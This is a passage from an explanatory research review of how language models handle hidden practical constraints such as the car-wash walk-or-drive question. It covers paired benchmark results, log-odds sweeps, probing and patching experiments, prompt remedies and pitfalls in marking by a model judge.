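| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | | |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstates their performance. The overstatement ranges from 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4 and is statistically significant for each model after correction for multiple comparisons. This was the study's main preregistered comparison and is its best-supported result.

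The rankings change too. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on constraint-present questions, with a perfect score, but fourth in balanced accuracy. DeepSeek R1 gains three places to come second, while GPT-5.4 drops two places to ninth. These changes are less certain than the overstatement. The 95% confidence interval for selectivity is 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, so their order could easily change with another 100 scenarios. The gap between the top five models and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is much harder to attribute to chance.

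The errors are also consistent. Using each model's most common answer to each question, Li and colleagues found only one reversed pair among the 1,000 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied the constraint in 19 scenarios, choosing the constraint-respecting action in both versions, and never missed a constraint. GPT-OSS-120B also over-applied it in 19 scenarios but missed it in 14. Llama 4 Scout over-applied it in 39 and missed it in 19.

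Balanced accuracy gives the two versions equal weight, but a user might reasonably weight them differently. If the constraint applies in a share *q* of the questions people ask, a model's expected accuracy is *q* × p_A + (1 − *q*) × (1 − p_R). On the CORE-100 figures, Opus 4.6 would be right more often than DeepSeek R1 only if *q* were above about 64%. Nobody has measured *q* for everyday questions, so it is not known which of the two models would be right more often in ordinary use.

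One error can also have worse consequences than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel but still gets the card, whereas someone who walks to the car wash to have a car cleaned has to go back for the car. A user who mainly wants to avoid failed errands may reasonably accept that Opus 4.6 over-applies constraints, since it never misses one. But its perfect score is still not evidence that it always notices whether a constraint applies.

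### The human reference

The raters had a selectivity of 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876, but its confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so the difference is far too small to show that it does better than people. The intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human figure, so the data don't clearly separate them from the raters either.

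The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the same ratings were used to select the questions and to calculate the human figure. A scenario was included only if at least four of five raters chose the constraint-respecting action in the constraint-present version and at least four of five chose the other action in the paired version. The raters' selectivity on these scenarios therefore can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however low it was on the rejected ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is optimistic. Having new raters answer the finished questions would give a fairer one.

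The raters made the same kind of error as the models, though less often. They over-applied the constraint in 9.8% of ratings and missed it in 3.5%. The wording may be part of the reason, since constraint-absent versions averaged 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 for naturalness, depending on the round, and constraint-present versions averaged 4.0 to 4.2. A reader who finds a question odd may answer the more familiar question it resembles. This could explain a baseline of errors shared by people and models, and the two DeepSeek models, at 12%, are barely above the raters' rate. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, which over-applied constraints three to four times as often as the raters did on the same text.

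### Presence constraints

| Constraint family | Example of the constraint | Accuracy in the earlier benchmark | p_A in CORE-100 | p_R in CORE-100 | Selectivity in CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capability | A sofa is too heavy to carry home | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% | above 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
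| Scope | The gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | above 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | above 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The models still do worst on presence constraints when tested with paired questions. Averaged over the ten models, p_A is 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other family. The rate of over-applied constraints is similar in all five families. For validity, scope and procedure, the models almost never missed a constraint, so a test without the constraint-absent versions would have shown almost no errors in those families.

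Individual models varied widely around the averages. On constraint-present questions in the presence family, Llama 4 Scout chose the constraint-respecting action in 28% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 47%, GPT-OSS-120B in 48%, Qwen3-32B in 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69% and DeepSeek R1 in 85%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 reached 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem". That is true of GPT-5.4, but by July 2026 four of the ten models rarely or never missed presence constraints, and their remaining errors were mostly of the opposite kind. The breakdown is exploratory and covers only 16 presence scenarios, so a few unusual questions could change the figures noticeably.

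Presence constraints may be hard partly because of the cues that come with them. In the earlier benchmark, proximity was the hardest cue family, at 74.0% compared with 83% to 91% for the others, and a short distance is the obvious cue in a question about whether to take the car. Pairing presence constraints with cost cues would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the constraint and how much from the cue, but Li and colleagues found no natural scenarios that combine the two.

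### Other question formats and newer models

CORE-100 tests a narrow skill. Every question is in English and offers two options, one of which is right. A person asking for advice usually offers no such list, and a good answer may have to raise a problem that the question doesn't hint at. Wu and colleagues tested that with their impossible requests, also in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, first on CORE-100, recognised the problem and declined to go ahead in 14.4% of cases, which put it tenth of 12 models. GPT-5.4, ninth of ten on CORE-100, came fourth with 41.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%. A model's rank on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other. Wu and colleagues' questions have no feasible twins, though, so a model that objects to everything would do well on them.

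Even question sets that look almost identical can give different results. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports May 2026 results on a set called CORE100, without the hyphen, for which Qwen3-32B judged the answers. Selectivity calculated from its accuracy figures is 0.61 for GPT-5.4, the same as in July, but 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.82 in July. The paper also classes GPT-5.4 as balanced between the two errors, while in July GPT-5.4 over-applied constraints almost four times as often as it missed them. Differences in the questions, the marking or the models themselves could explain this, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. The July results are more credible because humans validated the set's answers and no model acted as judge, but the discrepancies are a reason not to mix figures from the two sets.

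Using Claude to draft the scenarios could have favoured the two Claude models, although they came only fourth and sixth. Leaked questions are less of a concern than in an unpaired test, because a model that has memorised "drive" as the answer to the car wash question gets the constraint-present version right but the twin wrong if it repeats that answer there.

All ten models are July 2026 versions, and several have successors. The closest paired evidence on newer models comes from engineering, where the hidden problem is a physical limit or an inconsistency that makes a calculation meaningless. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026) pairs valid problems with flawed ones. In one family of problems, GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 flawed versions but also flagged 15 of the 20 valid versions as flawed, for a selectivity of 0.20. In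 the same family, Claude Opus 5 flagged none of the 20 valid versions, but under one set of conditions it rejected only one of the 20 flawed ones, for a selectivity of 0.05. Both models fail to distinguish the versions, but a test using only the flawed ones would have made GPT-6-Luna look nearly perfect and Claude Opus 5 nearly useless.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), also from October, compares successive Claude models on 30 such pairs. At first Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8. In 17 pairs only Opus 5 rejected the flawed version, and in one pair only Opus 4.8 did. This advantage almost vanished in a later run, when Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 flawed problems, close to the nine that Opus 4.8 rejected. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. The CORE-100 scores would not reveal a swing of that kind, because the seven samples behind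 each score all come from a single month and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of scenarios.

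## What happens between the cue and the decision inside a model

Paired answers show whether a constraint changed a model's choice, but not how close the choice was. A model that leans slightly towards walking and one that is almost certain of it can give the same recommendation. Researchers can see the difference in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by reading the probability of each possible answer.

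Li and colleagues did this with seven such models: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Their question put the car wash 100 metres from home. They added "Final:" after the question and computed the probability each model assigned to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The models could not write out any reasoning first, so these probabilities measure an immediate preference. Across six phrasings of the question, GPT-OSS-120B always preferred driving and the other six models always preferred walking.

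### Log-odds

The score for each question is a difference between two natural logarithms:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

If a model gives walking a probability of 90% and driving 10%, walking is nine times as probable, and the score is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the probabilities are equal, the score is 0, and if they are reversed, it is −2.2. Each additional point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7.

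The same cue can change one model's answer but not another's. On the car wash question, Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 and Qwen3-4B averaged +13.8, which is nearly a million to one in favour of walking. If a reminder about the car lowered both scores by 4.4, Qwen3.5-27B would prefer driving by nine to one, but Qwen3-4B would still prefer walking by about 12,000 to one.

### The distance sweep

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop at each distance. The right answer depends on the distance for the coffee shop, but not for the car wash.

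In all seven models, both the car wash curve and the coffee shop curve fall as the distance grows. Their shapes are similar (the correlations range from 0.80 to 0.97), but the car wash curve is lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points. This gap shows that the models don't ignore the goal altogether, because the two curves would then coincide. But the constraint doesn't determine the decision either. If it did, the car wash curve would be flat and well below zero at all 14 distances, while the coffee shop curve would fall from positive to negative.

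| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Distance at which driving first wins, car wash | Distance at which driving first wins, coffee shop | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
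| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

The goal affects the preference. Qwen3-8B starts to favour driving at 1 kilometre for a coffee and at 200 metres for a car wash. But it treats the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against a short walk, and at 100 metres it still favours walking to the car wash.

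"The same shape, shifted" is only an approximation. A correlation ignores how steep the curves are, and in five of the seven models the gap between them is wider at 10 metres than it is on average. That is slightly closer to the pattern expected if the constraint governed the decision, where the curves would be furthest apart at short distances and both would favour driving at long ones. A car wash curve that sloped gently but stayed below zero wouldn't be an error, because a long distance is a further reason to drive. But six of the seven car wash curves cross zero, which is the clearest evidence against the constraint governing the decision.

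Two further sweeps, on six of the models, suggest that the size of the shift decides whether the answer is right. One varied the price at a cheaper shop that did not offer the service the asker needed. Five models chose the suitable shop at every price. The other varied the distance the asker had to get a heavy purchase home, and four models never recommended carrying it. The models' preferences still changed with the price or distance, but the constraint had a larger effect. This fits the benchmark results, in which capability and scope constraints were easier than presence constraints.

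### Why GPT-OSS-120B gets it right

GPT-OSS-120B favours driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, but mostly because it has a general bias towards driving. Its score for the coffee shop at the same distance is only +0.9, which corresponds to a 29% probability of driving when just the two answers are counted.

The constraint moves GPT-OSS-120B's score by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller model gets the car wash question wrong because it starts from +4.6. If GPT-OSS-120B started there too, the three-point drop the constraint causes at 10 metres would leave it at +1.6, and it would recommend walking. If a test recorded only the final choice, the larger model would appear to notice the constraint and the smaller one to miss it, even though both respond to it in much the same way.

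Li and colleagues also ran the sweep with a tyre shop, where GPT-OSS-120B prefers walking at the shortest distances. This would be stronger evidence if the official answer, to drive, were clearly correct. But the asker has a flat tyre, and Li and colleagues' own list of constraints includes driving on a flat tyre as an impossible plan.

A model's immediate preference may also differ from the answer it gives after writing out a full response. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, the correct choice, in all 12 phrasings of the car wash question and a similar one about a gas station, while Qwen3.5-27B preferred it in none. When the two models wrote full answers to the presence questions in the Heuristic Override Benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B was right 31.7% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 78.3%. The questions were different, but the reversal is large enough to make these immediate preferences a poor guide to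 the answers users would get.

### Masking the goal or the distance

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues replaced either the goal or the distance in the car wash question and measured how much the score changed. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal in six models. The revised version gives the ratio separately for each kind of replacement and adds GPT-OSS-120B.

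| Replacement | The goal becomes | The distance becomes | Effect of distance ÷ effect of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | a blank | a blank | 1.3 to 37.1 |
| Vaguer phrase | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 0.5 to 18.7 |
| Opposite phrase | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 4.2 to 38.2 |

Without GPT-OSS-120B, the bottom row matches the original claim almost exactly. That row is the least fair comparison of the three because it makes the distance a thousand times longer. Replacing the car wash with a coffee can't be measured on the same scale, so the ratio depends heavily on the choice of 100 kilometres. The vaguer phrases have the opposite problem, because "not far from my home" still describes a short distance. With those phrases, GPT-OSS-120B's decision was affected twice as much by the goal as by the distance.

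Li and colleagues now treat the ratios as only a rough ranking, and the figure of 38 is best ignored. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and replacement, the distance mattered more than the goal, which is good evidence about this question at 100 metres.

The March version also presented two other sweeps as proof that the failure extends beyond distance. One varied the time saved, and the other varied how car-related a shop's name sounds. The revision drops that claim. The comparison curve never crosses zero in either sweep, so it cannot show what a normal response to the cue looks like. Some of the names were also a problem, because a gas station "with a car care center" may well repair tyres.

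### Reading and replacing internal states

The sweeps and masking experiments vary the input and record the output. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), by three of the five researchers from Li and colleagues' study, examines the stages in between. They argue that models represent the hidden constraint internally, but that it doesn't influence the decision.

A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers that draw on the rest of the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and uses the total to predict a label, such as "constraint present" or "constraint absent". A successful probe shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this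 does not show that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a cue. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) defines it as replacing an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measuring the effect on the output. For example, a researcher can save a hidden state while the model reads "the couch is far too heavy to carry", then insert it while the model reads the same question without that clause. If the model's answer shifts toward hiring a van, something in the inserted state caused the shift.

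### The four conditions

The August study sets out four conditions and tests them on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

The first condition, knowledge, requires a probe to tell constraint-present from constraint-absent questions with more than 80% accuracy. The second, symmetry, requires the probe to do about equally well on both versions. The third, routing, requires the probe's total to rise and fall with the model's preference for the right answer over the shortcut, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30. To test repair, the researchers took the hidden state from a prompt that states the constraint and inserted it into the other versions. The patch had to raise the preference for the right answer by more than one nat (the study's name for the log-odds unit used above) in the constraint-present version and change it by no more than one nat in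 the constraint-absent version.

| Condition | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: best probe accuracy | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Symmetry: difference in accuracy | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing: correlation at that layer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair: effect when the constraint is present | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Repair: effect when the constraint is absent | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

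Both models meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The patch works in Qwen3-14B but has no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that missed constraints are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", and that GPT-OSS-20B is a clear example.

The paper defines the bottleneck as meeting the knowledge, symmetry and repair conditions while failing routing. Qwen3-14B fits this definition, but GPT-OSS-20B does not, because it also fails repair. The argument depends on what the probe read, since a failed patch could equally mean that the model has the constraint but cannot use it or that the probe was reading something else.

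### What the probe may have read

The study's 100 scenarios come from the older Heuristic Override Benchmark. The study calls them CORE100, but they are not the carefully matched CORE-100 pairs. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.6% on the constraint-present versions and 60.4% on the constraint-absent ones. These scores are consistent with that source, since they are within three points of the model's results on the older benchmark and well below its CORE-100 results.

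The paired questions in that benchmark often differ in more than the constraint. For example, one original question is about moving a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it or hire movers. Its rewrite reads, in full, "I need to move a desk lamp upstairs. Quickest way?" A probe could tell these apart by their length, or by whether the question names two options, without detecting anything about weight. The researchers kept all versions of a scenario together when they divided the data into training and test sets. This prevents a probe from passing the test by memorising details of a scenario, such as the safe, but it could still learn phrasing that the rewrites share.

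The usual check is to train a classifier on the wording alone and see how much better the probe does. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using the strongest such classifier one can build when the label separates two sets of texts, as it does here. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy, but a classifier using only word frequencies reached 73%. The August study reports no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of its 94.5% or 88.0% reflects the constraint.

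The probe's accuracy at each layer hints at what it detects. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy reaches 87.5% by layer 4 and hardly improves afterwards, as one would expect if the probe mostly detects simple features of the text. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy reaches 80% at layer 3 and then climbs slowly to 94.5% at layer 27. The later gain is more likely to reflect something the model computes, though it could still come from a subtler property of the wording.

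The symmetry condition doesn't help to decide this. A probe that recognised the rewrites by their length could be equally accurate on both versions.

The routing result is also difficult to interpret. The probe's total should be high when the constraint is present and low when it is absent. But the study appears to measure the model's preference towards whichever answer is right for each version, since Qwen3-14B's average preference is positive for both. A model that used the constraint perfectly would then score high on both versions, and pooling them could give a correlation near zero. If the researchers did pool them, a low correlation is no evidence of a routing failure. (They also write that the highest correlation at any layer is below 0.30 in both models, although the figure for GPT-OSS-20B is 0.302.)

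### What the patches changed

The study's most striking result is in Qwen3-14B, where something in the inserted state shifted the preference by +6.38 nats, multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 590. Differences in wording between the two versions cannot explain the shift, because this patch used the same question with and without a stated constraint.

It is less clear whether the patch corrected any mistakes. Qwen3-14B already preferred the right answer by about four to one on average before the patch, and by about 2,400 to one after it. That average covers all 100 scenarios, including those the model would have got right without the patch, and the study doesn't report how many preferences changed from wrong to right.

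It is also unclear what the patch carried over. The researchers replaced the entire hidden state at the end of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that depth the state may already contain a nearly finished decision to hire the movers, so the patch could have copied the answer along with the constraint, or instead of it. Inserting only the part of the state that the probe reads would be a more precise test. Inserting states from unrelated scenarios would show whether any prompt with a stated constraint has the same effect. The paper mentions a control with shuffled donors but gives no results for it.

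The unsuccessful patch in GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence that the model cannot use what it represents, because faulty routing is only one possible explanation. The reported patch was at layer 20, where little processing remains, although the probe is just as accurate at layer 7. GPT-OSS-20B also normally writes out its reasoning before answering, so the end of the prompt may be the wrong place to look for its decision. Patches also often fail in other models. When *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) inserted states from written reasoning into runs without it, only 17% recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

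### How far the thesis holds

Better-controlled studies have found the general pattern in other tasks. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials that the model had got wrong, and the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Restricting the probe to failures measures what a model "knows but does not use" more directly than averaging accuracy over successes and failures.

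*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) compared eight trained models with untrained copies that had random weights, using geometric constraints in engineering sketches, such as whether two lines are parallel. On a scale from 0 to 1, probes for these constraints scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the trained models and 0.48 to 0.55 on the untrained ones, so training had made the constraints easier to decode. When asked for the constraint directly, the trained models scored between 0.03 and 0.34.

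In the same study, Liang and colleagues also probed for a second property, whether a whole sketch had too few or too many constraints. The probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained ones. Without the untrained models as a control, they could have mistaken a property of the input for something the models had learned.

It is therefore plausible that models sometimes represent a hidden constraint and fail to act on it. The answers Wu and colleagues got by asking about the missing fact separately also suggest this. The August study adds good evidence by showing that a state taken from a prompt that spells out the constraint can strongly change Qwen3-14B's preference. It doesn't show that the same state was present but unused when the constraint was unstated.

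The study shows that a patch can work in one model and fail in another, but two models are too few to explain why, because Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B come from different companies and differ in design and training as well as in their typical errors. The study classes GPT-OSS-20B as prone to missing constraints because its accuracy differs by 10.3 points between the two versions, just above the 10-point cut-off. It also states that seven models that over-apply constraints, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, share the internal pattern found in the two patched models, but it reports no probe or patch for any of the seven.

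Li and colleagues suggest probing and patching on the matched pairs as a natural next step. A pair that differs only in "couch" and "lamp" would remove most of the clues from length and phrasing, but a probe could still learn which objects are heavy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a standard remedy of training the probe without any examples that contain a given word, then testing it on those examples. A probe trained without couches or lamps would have to classify the pair using what it had learned from other objects.

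## Whether prompts and longer reasoning help, and how marking can mislead

Any user can change a prompt, while few can edit a model's hidden states. Jo develops InterviewMate, an app that coaches people through job interviews. The app once answered the car wash question correctly when the usual chat assistants did not, and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions was responsible. In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the car wash described as 100 metres away.

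| Instructions before the question | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and reasoning framework | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, framework and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Role, framework, facts and background notes | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The facts available to the model described a user called Sarah who was at home, with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs.

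The framework was STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), which job candidates use to structure their interview answers. It makes the model write down what the user needs to accomplish before recommending anything. In all 17 successful runs with the role and framework alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. Jo argues that once the model has written down the goal, the rest of the answer builds on it. That fits how language models work, since each new word depends on the text so far. But the model may also have been likely to recommend driving already, and worded the task to match.

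The difference between 30% and 85% is too large to put down to chance (p = 0.001). Jo credits the facts with a further 10 percentage points and the background notes with 5, but these gains amount to two runs and one run. Even the whole rise from 17 runs to 20 could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.23 by the same test).

Jo also challenged each wrong answer by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases without the framework and in two of four with it. Jo suspects that a step-by-step argument for walking is harder to abandon than a casual recommendation. That is plausible, but four cases are very little evidence.

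Jo's first marking program searched each reply for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any reply that contained both as ambiguous, so every set of instructions scored 0%. A second program looked for phrases that express a recommendation, such as "should drive", and produced the results above.

Jo had no constraint-absent version of the question, so the framework may simply have made the model recommend driving to everyone.

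### The framework inside a longer prompt

In March 2026 Jo repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short framework prompt alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. Jo then placed the same framework inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

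*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes the fall to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, the model opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the framework, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

The 40 main runs only partly fit this explanation. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned the constraint anywhere, so the model was not noticing it too late. With the second profile, five of the 14 failed replies mentioned it.

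The long prompt also differed from the short one in several ways. It included instructions to play a job candidate facing an interviewer and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Jo did not move the framework to another position or remove individual lines, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question on its own, so the perfect score may be due as much to the newer model as to the framework.

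Despite these doubts, a prompt that works by itself still needs retesting inside the instructions that will surround it. For this reason, Jo withdrew the suggestion that the February results had validated the app's own prompt.

### Remedies scored on pairs

Li and colleagues supplied the missing constraint-absent questions in July 2026. They tested three prompts on four models, using the matched pairs of CORE-100. In the first prompt, they told the model to think step by step. In the second, they told it to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, and in the third, to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. The third prompt is the closest to Jo's framework.

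They measured how much each prompt changed selectivity (S):

change in S = change in p_A − change in p_R

A prompt that only makes a model more cautious raises both rates by the same amount and gains nothing.

| Model (July 2026) | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | **+0.041** |
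| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |

Six of the twelve changes are positive and six are negative. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, twelve independent tests at the 5% threshold would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result by chance. Li and colleagues therefore preregistered all twelve and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. Only one change remained significant after correction. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised selectivity from about 0.84 to 0.88, with a corrected p-value of 0.038.

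The same prompt may have harmed GPT-OSS-120B. The model's accuracy fell by 5.4 points on constraint-present questions, which the prompt was supposed to help with. Its loss of selectivity was not statistically significant after correction, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a remedy that works across models.

The prompts had almost nothing to fix in Claude Opus 4.6, whose only fault was over-applying constraints. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B missed some constraints, so they had more room to improve, but they didn't improve reliably either.

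The answer format may have made the prompts less effective. CORE-100 requires the choice at the start of the answer, so a model that does no separate reasoning beforehand may choose before listing any conditions. Jo suspected that this order causes trouble. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each prompt, and the four models they tested did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Jo's first experiment. A better prompt could exist, but an 85-point improvement on one famous question does not reliably predict how the same kind of prompt will perform on 100 pairs.

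Another prompt, outside the twelve planned tests, clearly made answers worse. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1 remained about as likely to respect a real constraint, but its rate of over-applying constraints rose from 12% to 43%. This harm would not have shown up in a test that used only questions with a real constraint.

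### An overall gain that hid a loss

In March 2026, Li and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, their earlier and more loosely paired set of 500 prompts. Asking models to list the necessary conditions raised overall accuracy by 9.0 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6.3 points for GPT-5.4, but barely changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote that this instruction helped most with the failure they had identified.

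Their revised paper divides the results by type of question. It also uses a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if all ten runs are correct. On that measure Llama 4 Scout still improves overall, from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on constraint-present questions it falls from 66.9% to 57.0%. Converting the percentages to numbers of prompts shows where the gain comes from:

| Type of prompt | Total | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
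|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint present | 142 | 95 | 81 | −14 |
| Constraint absent | 141 | 40 | 82 | +42 |
| Variants and controls | 217 | 121 | 126 | +5 |
| All | 500 | 256 | 289 | +33 |

The instruction to list conditions was meant to stop models from missing constraints, but Llama 4 Scout missed more of them when given it. Its overall score rose because it applied fewer constraints that were not there. A user might well welcome that trade, since Llama 4 Scout was very prone to applying nonexistent constraints. Still, the result contradicts Li and colleagues' first explanation, that the prompt works by helping models notice hidden constraints.

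The prompt worked better for GPT-5.4. On the older benchmark, the model's accuracy rose by 10.6 points on constraint-present questions and by 12.1 on constraint-absent ones, but on CORE-100 the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.044. GPT-5.4 may have done better on the older benchmark because free-form answers let it write its list before choosing. That benchmark's looser pairs and its reliance on a model judge could also explain the disagreement.

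### Stating the constraint

Telling a model the constraint outright works more reliably. In July 2026, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time when a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" was added to each CORE-100 question.

Llama 4 Scout gained the most from the informative clause, scoring 16 points higher than with an irrelevant clause. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B, 7 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for DeepSeek R1. For the other five models, the difference was between −1 and +2 points because they were already right at least 93% of the time.

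These gains seem to conflict with Jo's result, in which facts about the car helped in only 30% of runs. The results probably differ because of what the added text contained. Jo told the model that the car was in the driveway but not why that mattered. The CORE-100 clauses state the prerequisite itself, though never the action to take.

This does little for ordinary users, because someone who knows which constraint to mention rarely needs the advice. It is more useful to a company that runs an assistant for a narrow purpose, such as booking repairs, and can list the usual prerequisites in advance. The company would also need to test the list on questions where the prerequisites don't apply, because these gains were measured only on questions where a constraint applied.

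### How a model judge can reverse a result

Researchers who collect free-form answers often need a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge for the Heuristic Override Benchmark. The judge's instructions included the question, the correct answer, the tempting wrong answer and a description of the constraint. For questions without a constraint, the description said there was none.

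Two people re-marked 300 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On average they agreed with the judge 89.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (92.0%). They agreed with the judge least on the 91 constraint-absent answers, at 86.8% for one person and 74.7% for the other. Llama 4 Scout's large gain was in this category.

Li and colleagues then tested what happens when the judge receives the wrong background information. They had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 answers, 12 from each of the ten models on each of four versions of the questions, under two rubrics (sets of marking instructions). A simple program had already recorded every choice, so the correct marks were known. The shared rubric described the same constraint for every version of a scenario, including the version edited to remove it. The neutral rubric did not describe the constraint.

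| Version of the question | Agreement with the answer key, shared rubric | Agreement, neutral rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint present | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Constraint stated outright | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Irrelevant clause added | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Constraint absent | 25 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| All | 385 of 480 | 480 of 480 |

On the constraint-absent questions, 96 of the 120 answers were correct, but under the shared rubric the judge marked 95 of those 96 wrong. It also marked the 24 incorrect answers wrong, so only one answer passed. A paper using these marks would therefore report an accuracy below 1% instead of the true 80%.

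A researcher who stores one description for each scenario can easily make this mistake by sending it to the judge with every version. Suppose the question is about carrying a lamp home, but the description says the object is too heavy to carry. An answer that recommends carrying it contradicts the description, and one that recommends hiring a van probably contradicts the answer key, so almost no answer can pass.

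The judge marks three of the four versions perfectly, and all its errors fall on the questions designed to detect over-applied constraints. Its overall agreement of 80% might not raise suspicion, but a model that answered every pair correctly would get a selectivity close to zero. The model would appear to always apply the constraint, and the researchers would blame it for the judge's error.

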